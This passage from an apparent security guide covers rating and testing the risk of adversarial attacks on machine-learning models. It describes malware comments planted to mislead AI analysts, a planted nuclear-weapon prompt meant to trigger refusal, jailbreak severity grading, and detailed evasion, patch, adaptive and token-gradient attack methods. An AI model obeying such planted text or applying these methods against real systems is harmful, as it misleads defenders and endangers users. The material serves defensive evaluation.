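An attack's success rate in the laboratory also has a limited effect on the rating. The yearly likelihood is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that fool the product, times the share of those that the safeguards fail to stop. Improving an attack from 50% to 100% success at most doubles the likelihood, which raises it by less than a third of a grade on a scale where each grade is ten times as likely as the one below. The number of people who try an attack, however, can differ by a factor of thousands between a spam filter and a road sign.

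Multiplying the grades can rank a rare disaster below a milder, more likely event, which matters for safety. An event with likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 5, while an event with likelihood 2 and impact 3 scores 6. On the scale above, however, the first costs an average of $100,000 a year and the second costs $10,000. Adding the grades ranks them correctly, at 6 and 5, because each step in a grade represents a factor of ten. All three cases above add up to 7.

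### Published severity schemes

Microsoft has published two rating schemes that give different results. In their 2019 threat model, Marshall and colleagues grade an attack by the kind of error it causes. Targeted misclassification, in which the attacker makes an input pass for a class it doesn't belong to, is "Critical". So is source/target misclassification, in which the attacker forces a chosen label onto a given input, for instance so that a malicious file goes undetected. Random misclassification, where any wrong answer will do, and confidence reduction, where the model becomes less sure of a correct answer, are both "Important". Marshall and colleagues reason by analogy with ordinary security, comparing an attacker who can choose the model's answer to an intruder who has gained remote control of a computer, and an attacker who can only cause errors to someone who causes a temporary outage.

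The later scheme grades the consequence instead. In its 2023 announcement *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, Microsoft counts a perturbation as a vulnerability only if it consistently produces wrong outputs and has a demonstrable effect on security. If only the attacker sees the manipulated answer, the case is out of scope. The classification itself grades an input perturbation as "Critical" if it lets the attacker steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the user doing anything, and as "Important" if the user has to click on something. If the attacker can only influence the output, it is a "Content-related issue", which a different process handles.

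A draft of OWASP's *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023) gives a third set of numbers. Its first entry is "input manipulation attack".

| Scheme | What it grades | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | Targeted misclassification | Critical |
| | Source/target misclassification | Critical |
| | Random misclassification | Important |
| | Confidence reduction | Important |
| Microsoft, later scheme | Data theft or privileged action, no user interaction | Critical |
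| | The same, with some user interaction | Important |
| | Influence over the output only | Content-related issue |
| OWASP | Exploitability | 5 (Easy) |
| | Detectability | 3 (Moderate) |
| | Technical impact | 5 (Difficult) |

OWASP describes its scores as a sample for one scenario, an altered picture of a cat, and leaves the real assessment to the operator. The scores are hard to use even as a sample. The draft justifies the technical impact score of 5 by the skill the attack requires, which affects likelihood, not harm. A defender might also misread the detectability score, which is lower for attacks that are harder to detect. OWASP considers data poisoning harder to detect and scores it 2, so adding up the scores gives the better-hidden attack a lower total.

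These schemes can give the same attack very different grades. A malicious email that slips past a filter is "Critical" under the 2019 threat model, probably a "Content-related issue" under Microsoft's later scheme, and medium on the grid above. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because a severity grade covers the harm if an attack works and mostly leaves out how often anyone will try it. Microsoft's scheme does consider ease of exploitation, but it is meant for sorting reports from security researchers and has no category that clearly fits a car that brakes for a false sign.

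OWASP also has the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It starts from CVSS, the 0-to-10 score that security teams give to ordinary software flaws, and adjusts it for traits of AI agents such as autonomy and access to tools, so it suits agents better than stand-alone classifiers. CVSS has a "Medium" band, from 4.0 to 6.9, but the band describes the severity of one flaw, not how much risk that flaw poses to a particular business.

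*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) ranks attacks for one particular system. The owner chooses a type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers a questionnaire about the system, how easily that attacker could reach its inputs, and how bad a wrong output would be. A language model rewords the questions to suit the product. The software then looks up success rates for similar attacks in a database built from the research literature, scores each attack and lists them in order of score. The team tried it on six applications, including an email security system, and reports close agreement with experts.

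Including the attacker and the deployment is a clear improvement on a fixed grade. The database is probably the weak point. Published rates were a poor guide to results on the four commercial cars, so an owner who relies on them may rank attacks in the wrong order. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top attack is worth worrying about.

The grid often gives adversarial examples a rating of "medium", but none of these schemes fixes that rating in advance. An assessor who records it has to justify it with facts about the deployment.

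### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Language models have a related problem with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its own safeguards and help with something its developer meant to block. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks when it re-released its model Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners in the work. About a week earlier, the US think tank CNAS (2026) had called for the US government to set up its own process for collecting jailbreak reports and assessing their severity.

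The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels. Anthropic calls the lowest, CJS-0, "Informational", and the four above it are Low for CJS-1, Medium for CJS-2, High for CJS-3 and Critical for CJS-4. Assessors score four things and add them up:

- capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, meaning how many different targets or tasks it works on;
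- ease of weaponization, meaning how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Capability gain and breadth roughly correspond to impact, and the other two factors to likelihood. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding the scores makes sense, as explained earlier.

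The scale has two unusual rules. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is. Otherwise, assessors may raise the total but not lower it. They might raise it if no fix is in sight, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have had a high capability gain. The same jailbreak today has none, because every scanner already detects the flaw. The same reasoning would apply equally well to classifiers, where an adversarial example matters only as far as it beats the attacker's other options.

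### What real attackers do

The likelihood grade should rest on evidence about attackers, which is scarcer than the large research literature suggests. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found no incidents caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

Apruzzese and colleagues then examined the output of a commercial phishing detector based on deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques that had been known for decades and still worked. They have published screenshots of 100 such pages.

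However, the sample contains only cases where the detector was unsure. A strong gradient attack can make a model confidently wrong, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with altered digits, and a phishing page that did this would not have been included. Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question about whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

A 2021 contest gives some idea of why attackers might not bother. Teams competed to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and were the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker paid by the hour might well prefer the third-placed team's attack. Yet only three of the 88 papers on attacking machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found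 at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 gave a cost in dollars.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it relies on the earlier work and adds no new search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker can use random trial and error instead of gradients, keeping whichever change helps most. So even if real attackers never compute gradients, a model that fails under gradient attack may still fail in practice.

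Attacks listed as "real-world" need to be sorted before they are counted. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reviews eight prominent cases, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE.

| Case | What happened | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax office | Thieves passed a face check with stolen photographs and deepfakes and took $77 million | Crime |
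| Cylance antivirus | Researchers added text that the product trusted to malicious files | Exercise, reported to the vendor |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a substitute model from data the product left in emails | Exercise, reported to the vendor |
| Face-recognition service | A badly configured server exposed code and training data | Security lapse, no known attack |
| Patterned patch on a hat | Researchers hid a face from recognition software | Academic study |
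| Voice check | Researchers played a sound that made one speaker pass for another | Academic study |
| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by querying it | Academic study |
| Search engine | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | Commercial dispute |

Only the tax fraud is clearly a crime in which someone fooled a model, and the thieves fabricated their inputs instead of slightly altering real ones. The two exercises against commercial products show that a criminal could have carried out those attacks. A catalogue entry is therefore good evidence that an attack is possible, but usually not that criminals use it.

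### Attackers who write to the model

Since 2025 there has been solid evidence that criminals and spies try to fool AI models. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes malware that contains messages for AI analysts. Security companies increasingly give the text inside a suspicious file to a language model and ask whether the file is dangerous. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, with text meant to sway that model. The earliest, FRUITSHELL, opens with a comment telling any AI that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers, but the script gives an attacker remote control of the computer.

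The best of these techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Those runs don't measure success in the field, where a language model may be only one of several checks. The text also has to be readable to work, so it is easy to search for.

The idea spreads quickly because it is easy to copy. The FRUITSHELL comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four attackers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to a named instructor who teaches simulated attacks, and then found it in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed criminal use.

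The security company ESET found a script from a Russia-aligned group that contains a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026). The comment does nothing when the script runs. ESET thinks it is meant to make an AI analyzing the script refuse to read any further.

Phishers have also begun to hide long, harmless texts in their emails in type too small for people to see. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* (2026) describes one email that contained an entire romance novel. An engineer at the email security company Sublime saw a few dozen cases in a week but had not seen the trick work.

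These attacks use written instructions or padding, not small perturbations or gradients. This fits the earlier view that attackers use whatever method is easiest. But the attacks should raise the likelihood grade for any language model that reads material from strangers, because people now attack such models.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues argue that most businesses don't need a robust model, meaning one that attackers can't easily fool. Their reasoning starts from the fact that hardened models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by hardening it, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the hardened model does as well on attacked inputs as on normal ones. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even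 when

$$pA = z.$$

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, leaving it above 94.05%.

Errors under attack often cost more. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster moves the money abroad. If an attack costs $r$ times as much as an ordinary error, the same assumptions give

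$$z = \frac{rpA}{1-p+rp}.$$

An attack rate of one in 10,000 with errors 100 times as costly gives nearly the same break-even point as the example above.

Real hardened models are much less accurate under attack than these assumptions imply. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Crawford and colleagues has 94.1% accuracy on clean inputs and 0.7% under attack, while the hardened one of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% and 45.8%. As a rough estimate, if all errors are equally harmful, the hardened network is better only if attackers send more than about 13% of all inputs. If errors under attack are 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.15%. The share of attacks on a spam filter could easily exceed either threshold, though most company models probably receive far fewer attacks.

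Hardening also costs money up front. Suppose hardening a model costs $1 million and prevents a net 45,000 errors over 10 million decisions. It then pays off only if the average error costs more than $22. Raff and colleagues put the extra computing needed for robust training at 100 to over 1,000 times the normal amount. That looks high, since training against a seven-step attack takes about eight gradient computations for every one in ordinary training.

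A company should try cheaper measures first. It can ask for a credit card before giving access, add hand-written rules that are hard for an attacker to get around, or retrain often enough that old attacks stop working. It should also have people check a random sample of the model's decisions, which puts an upper limit on $p$. If a sample of 3,000 decisions contains no attack, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of the total. The sample has to cover the period in question, because it can't include attacks that start later.

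Raff and colleagues still grade evasion "Realistic" for attackers with little or partial knowledge of the model, and "Impractical" for those with full knowledge, who would usually have easier ways to do damage. They also make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other targets with a high payoff, and for companies whose models end up inside other companies' products. In the Cylance case they consider a robust model one of the few workable defences, because anyone could buy the antivirus product and take it apart. They expect that as companies close the easier routes, the model will eventually become the easiest thing to attack.

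### Reasons to rate higher

A fooled model gives a wrong answer in the same form as a right one, so nobody may ever connect the harm to the input. Users of a spam filter complain, which gives the operator some idea of the failure rate. An investigator could trace a car crash to a misread sign only if they suspected the sign reader and still had the images. For the car, an empty incident database is therefore much weaker evidence that successful attacks are rare than it is for the filter, and the likelihood grade should have a wide range. If the grade could be anywhere from 1 to 3, the risk score runs from 5 to 15, and the top of that range is rated high.

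An attack that can be reused on many devices can be profitable even if it earns little from each, and an assessor who rates only the harm to a single device will miss this. Suppose that an attack costs $50,000 to develop, works on 35% of targets and earns $2 each time it works. The attacker breaks even at about 71,000 targets, far fewer than the millions of phones that may run the same software. The stickers that hid a stop sign from one of the tested cars would probably also work on many other cars of the same model.

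Publishing a model's weights removes the main obstacle to attacks that require full knowledge of it. If a product uses an open model, or a lightly modified version of one, an attacker can download the open model and compute gradients on their own computer. The effort required is also falling because AI agents can now write and run much of the attack code. Risk ratings from 2023 that were based on a shortage of skilled attackers are now out of date.

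An average is a poor guide where a wrong output can kill someone. The operator may decide that some outcomes are unacceptable at any realistic likelihood, and require safeguards whatever the score. Many organisations build this into their grids by rating every cell with the highest impact at least "high". On such a grid, the road-sign reader would move up from medium, while the spam filter, which also scores 10, would stay at medium.

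### The legal duty in the European Union

The law sets minimum requirements for some systems, whatever their risk rating. Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which it mentions by name. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so a provider needs a documented risk assessment to show that its measures are appropriate.

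In the Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that has little to do with the grid. It includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but probably none of the three cases above. The Act doesn't list spam filters, it exempts biometric checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, and it leaves cars to separate vehicle rules that are supposed to take the Act's requirements into account.

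The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should therefore take their dates from the current consolidated text of the Act.

### When to rate again

A rating is out of date once the facts behind it change. The operator should repeat it if any of the following happens:

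- Someone publishes or leaks the model's weights, or the operator switches to a base model with open weights.
- A researcher or criminal demonstrates an attack on the product, on a competitor's version or on a model it was built from.
- The product starts to act on outputs that a person used to approve, or the operator removes another safeguard.
- The interface begins to return confidence scores, accepts more queries or opens to anonymous users.
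- A language model in the system begins to read files, emails or web pages written by strangers.
- The number of copies or users grows about tenfold.
- The operator closes an easier route to the same goal, for example by replacing passwords with hardware keys.
- A random check of decisions turns up altered inputs, or the logs show someone probing the model.
- The product enters a new market or use in which an error does more harm or the law sets new duties.

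## Testing a classifier by attacking it

A risk rating requires an estimate of how often an attack would fool the model, and the most direct way to get that estimate is to attack the model. The tester first sets a perturbation budget, then attacks with full access to the parameters, then tries transfer attacks and query attacks. If the product uses a camera, the tester tries printed attacks last. Starting with full access makes the later results easier to interpret, because an attacker with less access should do no better.

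### Fixing the budget

The budget should follow from the threat model. A disguise that has to get past guards might have a limit on its area, while malware might have a limit on added bytes and have to pass tests showing that it still runs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testers, distinguishes testing a model because someone will attack it from testing it to see how far machine perception lags behind human perception. The conventional image budgets suit the second purpose better, and they vary between benchmarks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) allows 8/255 on ImageNet, while RobustBench allows 4/255.

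It is better to test several budgets than one, because the resulting curve of accuracy against budget shows how much the rating depends on the budget chosen. Large budgets also provide a check on the attack. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image grey, so if accuracy at that budget stays above the level of guessing, the attack is faulty.

### Four attacks with full access

Projected gradient descent is the usual starting point, but the tester has to choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein (2020) removed most of these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds.

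| Attack | How it searches | What it adds | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Projected gradient descent that sets its own step size | No step size to get wrong | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Works on overconfident models | 900 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | Succeeds on some images the others miss | 900 steps |
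| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | Needs no gradient | 5,000 queries |

The first attack starts with steps twice as large as the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point found so far. This lets the attack explore the whole permitted region before refining the result with smaller steps.

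The second attack deals with a numerical problem. Suppose a model gives three classes the scores 200, 100 and 0. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts scores to probabilities, and here the probability of any wrong class is about $e^{-100}$, or $10^{-44}$. Numbers that small get lost in rounding, so the computed gradient can be exactly zero although the model is no safer. Dividing all the scores by 100 gives 2, 1 and 0, which leaves every decision unchanged and brings the gradient back. Croce and Hein's loss doesn't depend on the scale at all. With $z_y$ for the correct class's score and $z_{(1)}, z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores, its untargeted form is

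$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

which is −0.5 for both sets of scores. On one published network with this problem, the first attack left 79.7% accuracy and the second left 41.2%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) was lower than the network's original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 45.8% under their own 20-step attack.

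The upper bound that an attack sets on robust accuracy can be tight. AutoAttack reduced one handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy to 93.96%, and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32% under the same perturbation budget. No other attack within that budget could lower the accuracy by more than another 0.64 points.

RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommend it only as a minimum test for a new defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes software that chooses the combination of attacks automatically.

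### Transfer attacks

The tester next estimates what an attacker could do without the model's parameters. This requires at least one ordinary and one hardened substitute model, because the better choice depends on the target. Fenaux and colleagues averaged results over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial examples made with ordinary substitutes lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 71 percentage points, but that of hardened targets by only 2.5 points. Examples made with hardened substitutes lowered the accuracy of the hardened targets by 7 to 9 points.

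The hardened substitute's robustness made little difference, so the tester doesn't need the most robust one available. The choice of attack matters more, and the strongest white-box attack is not necessarily the strongest transfer attack. When used on a hardened substitute, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of hardened targets by at most 12.8 points, while VNI-FGSM, an attack designed for transfer, lowered it by 17.2.

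Even 17 points is far less than the 43 points that Mądry and colleagues' network loses to an attacker with full access. A test report should give both figures, because the larger one applies if the parameters leak.

### Query attacks

In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's score for each class. Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, works as follows when the budget limits the change to each pixel:

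1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour value up or down by the full budget at random.
2. Pick a random square and move all its values for each colour up or down by the full budget.
3. Query the model. Keep the square if it reduced the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

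If the first square covers 5% of a 224-by-224 image, its sides are about 50 pixels long, and they shrink to about 3 pixels by the end of a 10,000-query run. On ImageNet, the attack needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier method.

In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label. This is much harder, because most small changes don't alter the label and so give the attacker no information. A common method starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, keeping it just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. A binary search between the two pictures can locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between them in ten queries. The attacker then needs perhaps 100 more queries to work out which way the boundary slopes, so 30 such rounds take 3,300 queries.

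As a rough guide, score-based attacks on undefended image classifiers need tens to a few thousand queries per image, and decision-based attacks need thousands to tens of thousands. Both need fewer queries when larger perturbations are allowed.

The tester should use the same interface as the attacker. If a product rounds its confidence to whole percentages, the attacker can't see most small improvements, and a test on exact scores will overstate the risk. A full test is too large to run on most live products. At 5,000 queries per image, 10,000 test images could require 50 million queries, so the tester will usually use a private copy.

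### Printed patches and cameras

To attack a system that uses a camera, the attacker often prints a patch and sticks it on an object. The patch can be any colours, so the budget limits its area and position instead of the change to each pixel. The attack is difficult because the object looks different each time the camera captures it.

Attackers deal with this by optimising over many random views, a technique known as expectation over transformation. Let $p$ be the patch and $t$ a random combination of rotation, distance, lighting and blur. The attacker looks for the patch that maximises

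$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x,p)),y)\big].$$

At each step they sample perhaps 30 combinations, compute the gradient for each, and adjust the patch along the average gradient. They must also restrict the patch to colours that a printer can reproduce.

The tester should report a patch's results separately for each distance, angle and lighting condition, because a patch with a good average can still fail in half the conditions. Suppose a patch has to lower a sign's score by 3 to hide the sign. One design lowers the score by 10 at 5 metres and by nothing at 15 metres, while another lowers it by 4 at both distances. The first has the better average but hides the sign only at 5 metres.

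The physical test needs two controls: the bare object, and the object with a random pattern the same size as the patch. If the random pattern works equally well, the patch works only by covering part of the object. The test also needs enough repetitions. If an attack fails three times out of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). After 30 failures out of 30, that upper limit falls to about 10%.

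### When a failed attack means little

A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust or because the gradient is useless. In the second case, known as gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist and another method may find them easily. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking.

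**Shattered gradients.** Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying the image. Changing a pixel from 52 to 53 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the real defence forwards but compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. They then use that gradient to move the pixel to 56, which rounds to 60 and changes the model's input.

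If the defence randomly resizes or shifts each image, a gradient computed for one version of the image may be wrong for the next. Averaging the gradient over many random versions solves this, as it does for printed patches.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients.** Some defences clean up an image by running it through a network many times. The gradient through this long chain can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. The attacker can avoid computing it by searching only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

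Masking often happens by accident, so a tester should look for it even if nobody meant to hide anything. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- A query or transfer attack does better than the white-box attack.
- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- Even with an unlimited budget, some attacks fail.
- Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

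These signs don't catch every case, and the first often appears as only a small gap between attacks. Square Attack matched or beat the gradient attacks on all nine of the handwritten-digit networks that Croce and Hein tested, with a lead of up to 5.6 points. A gap of that size is a reason to run more attacks, but it doesn't show that a defence is worthless.

### How published defences failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers all claimed robustness against attackers with full access, but had not proved it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, leaving between 0% and 9% accuracy, and partly broke the seventh, leaving 55%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One of them, the network of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

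The attacks that did this were adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs them with knowledge of the defence. Two years later, nearly every new defence came with a test its designers described as adaptive, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and broke all 13. The designers of 12 agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other didn't reply.

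Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they attacked, but they chose those defences to illustrate different ideas, so this success rate isn't an estimate for defences in general. The result is striking because they needed no new techniques. The original testers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

An adaptive attack starts with reading the code to find the parts the defence depends on. The attacker then chooses a loss that rises only as the model gets closer to a wrong answer. Many tests get this choice wrong. Suppose three networks vote on an image, and each is 90% confident in the correct label. An attacker who maximises the sum of their cross-entropy losses might push one network's confidence down to 0.001% and leave the others alone. The sum rises to 11.7, but the correct label still wins the vote by two to one. Pushing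 two networks down to 40%, with the other 60% on the same wrong label, raises the sum to only 1.9, but the wrong label wins.

Once the attacker has a suitable loss, they run the simplest search that might work, find out why it fails and change one thing at a time. If gradients don't help, a query attack may do better on the same loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. A weak attack used during training misses many adversarial examples, so the model never learns to resist them.

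The record hasn't improved much since. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 30 published defences that later analysis had found ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that process both images and text.

### Is evaluation getting harder?

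Image classifiers are in some ways easier to test, because the attacker's budget is a number and a program can count the wrong answers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models lacks both advantages. There is no agreed limit on what an attacker may write, and someone has to judge whether each answer is harmful. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, which makes mistakes. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the harmful answers that the judge also misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

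Rando and colleagues say that models' resistance to worst-case attacks has barely improved, though they accept the objection that newer models may be harder to attack in typical cases. Another objection is that small pixel changes were always a toy problem and that the field has now moved on to the real one. Rando and colleagues advise researchers to state whether they are demonstrating a real security problem or studying a well-defined scientific one, since the two need different evidence.

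*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of language-model defences typically test them with fixed or weak attacks, repeating a mistake that developers of image defences made before 2018.

### AI agents that write the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and has to return altered images within the budget. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 defences with code from real research projects and 24 that teachers of a self-study course rewrote to be easy to analyse.

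Carlini and colleagues had agents attack the 51 real defences in four stages. They recorded how many defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model at attacking them, got through at each stage.

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute a gradient | 22 |
| Succeed with a one-step attack | 13 |
| Succeed with a many-step attack | 11 |

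Most failures were caused by problems with the code. None of the models tested could break any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a library, but that failure is not evidence that the defences work. The later failures mostly involved masked gradients, which the agents never managed to fix.

The newest published scores, from July 2025, are in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). A group of agents together broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the real ones, while Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. These scores are well over a year old and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so current agents would probably do much better. In the earlier tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

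Agents have also begun to invent attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents whose attacks on language models' safeguards outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Testers therefore no longer have to wait for a specialist to develop an adaptive attack. If an agent's attack fails, that is still weak evidence of safety, and someone should check how far the agent got.

The benchmark counts a network as broken if an attack cuts its accuracy by more than half, which is only a convenient threshold. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network falls from 87.1% to 44.0%, just above the cutoff of 43.6%. A slightly weaker network would count as broken even if it performed exactly as its designers said.

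### What a test report should state

A second tester should be able to repeat the test from the report and see where it might have been too weak. It should state:

- the exact version of the model and of any steps before or after it, and whether the tester attacked the whole chain or only the model;
- the budget, the reason for it, and the results at smaller and larger budgets;
- the number of test inputs and the clean accuracy on those same inputs (with 1,000 inputs, a result near 50% is uncertain by about 3 points either way);
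- for each attack, the loss, steps, restarts or query limit, and the accuracy it left;
- the accuracy left when an input counts as lost if any attack succeeds on it;
- which substitute models the tester used, and whether they were hardened;
- what the adaptive attack targeted, and which attempts failed;
- how many queries successful attacks needed, and what the test cost in computing and working time;
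- for physical tests, the conditions, the number of runs and the results of both controls.

### Reading a results table

The figures below come from Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255. They give the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly. The second network uses a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers intended this to disrupt gradients.

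| | Mądry and colleagues | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1 | 79.3 |
| APGD-CE | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 44.3 | 32.3 |
| Targeted FAB | 44.8 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 53.1 | 20.4 |
| Any of the four | 44.0 | 18.5 |
| Original paper's figure | 47.0 | 52.4 |

The first network's results look as they should. The three gradient attacks' results are within half a point of each other, and the query attack is less effective than any of them.

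Square Attack uses no gradients, yet it reduced the second network's accuracy to 20.4%, 12 points lower than the best gradient attack did. An attacker with full access could have run the same queries, so the gradient attacks were too weak for this network. The FAB result also suggests this, because accuracy stayed at 79.3%, the same as without any attack, so FAB didn't fool the network on a single image.

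The original figure of 52.4% was therefore at least 33.9 points too high. The true robust accuracy may be even lower than 18.5%, because none of the four attacks was designed for this defence, which is one of the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks. An assessor should record the robust accuracy as "at most 18.5%" and ask for an adaptive attack before relying on the network.

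## Testing language models and vision-language models

A language model, unlike a classifier, can output any text, and the product using it may show that text to a customer or pass it to a robot's controls. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as a wrong answer before running any attack.

An attacker can't change text in tiny steps but can change pixels that way, and a vision-language model takes images as well as text. Its image encoder is a network that turns a picture into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the words. The gradient passes back through the language model and the encoder to the pixels, so projected gradient descent works much as it does on a classifier.

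To make the model write a chosen reply $y$ of $T$ tokens in response to an input $x$, the attacker lowers

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The whole reply becomes more probable as this sum falls. If the model gives each of five tokens a probability of 90%, it produces the full reply 59% of the time, but at 50% each this drops to 3%. A single word is therefore a much easier target than a sentence.

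### Using a gradient to choose words

A language model converts each token into a vector, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. There is usually no token exactly where the gradient points, but the gradient can still rank the tokens that exist. If $e_a$ is the vector of the current token, $e_b$ that of a possible replacement and $g$ the gradient at that position, the swap changes the loss by roughly

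$$(e_b-e_a)\cdot g.$$

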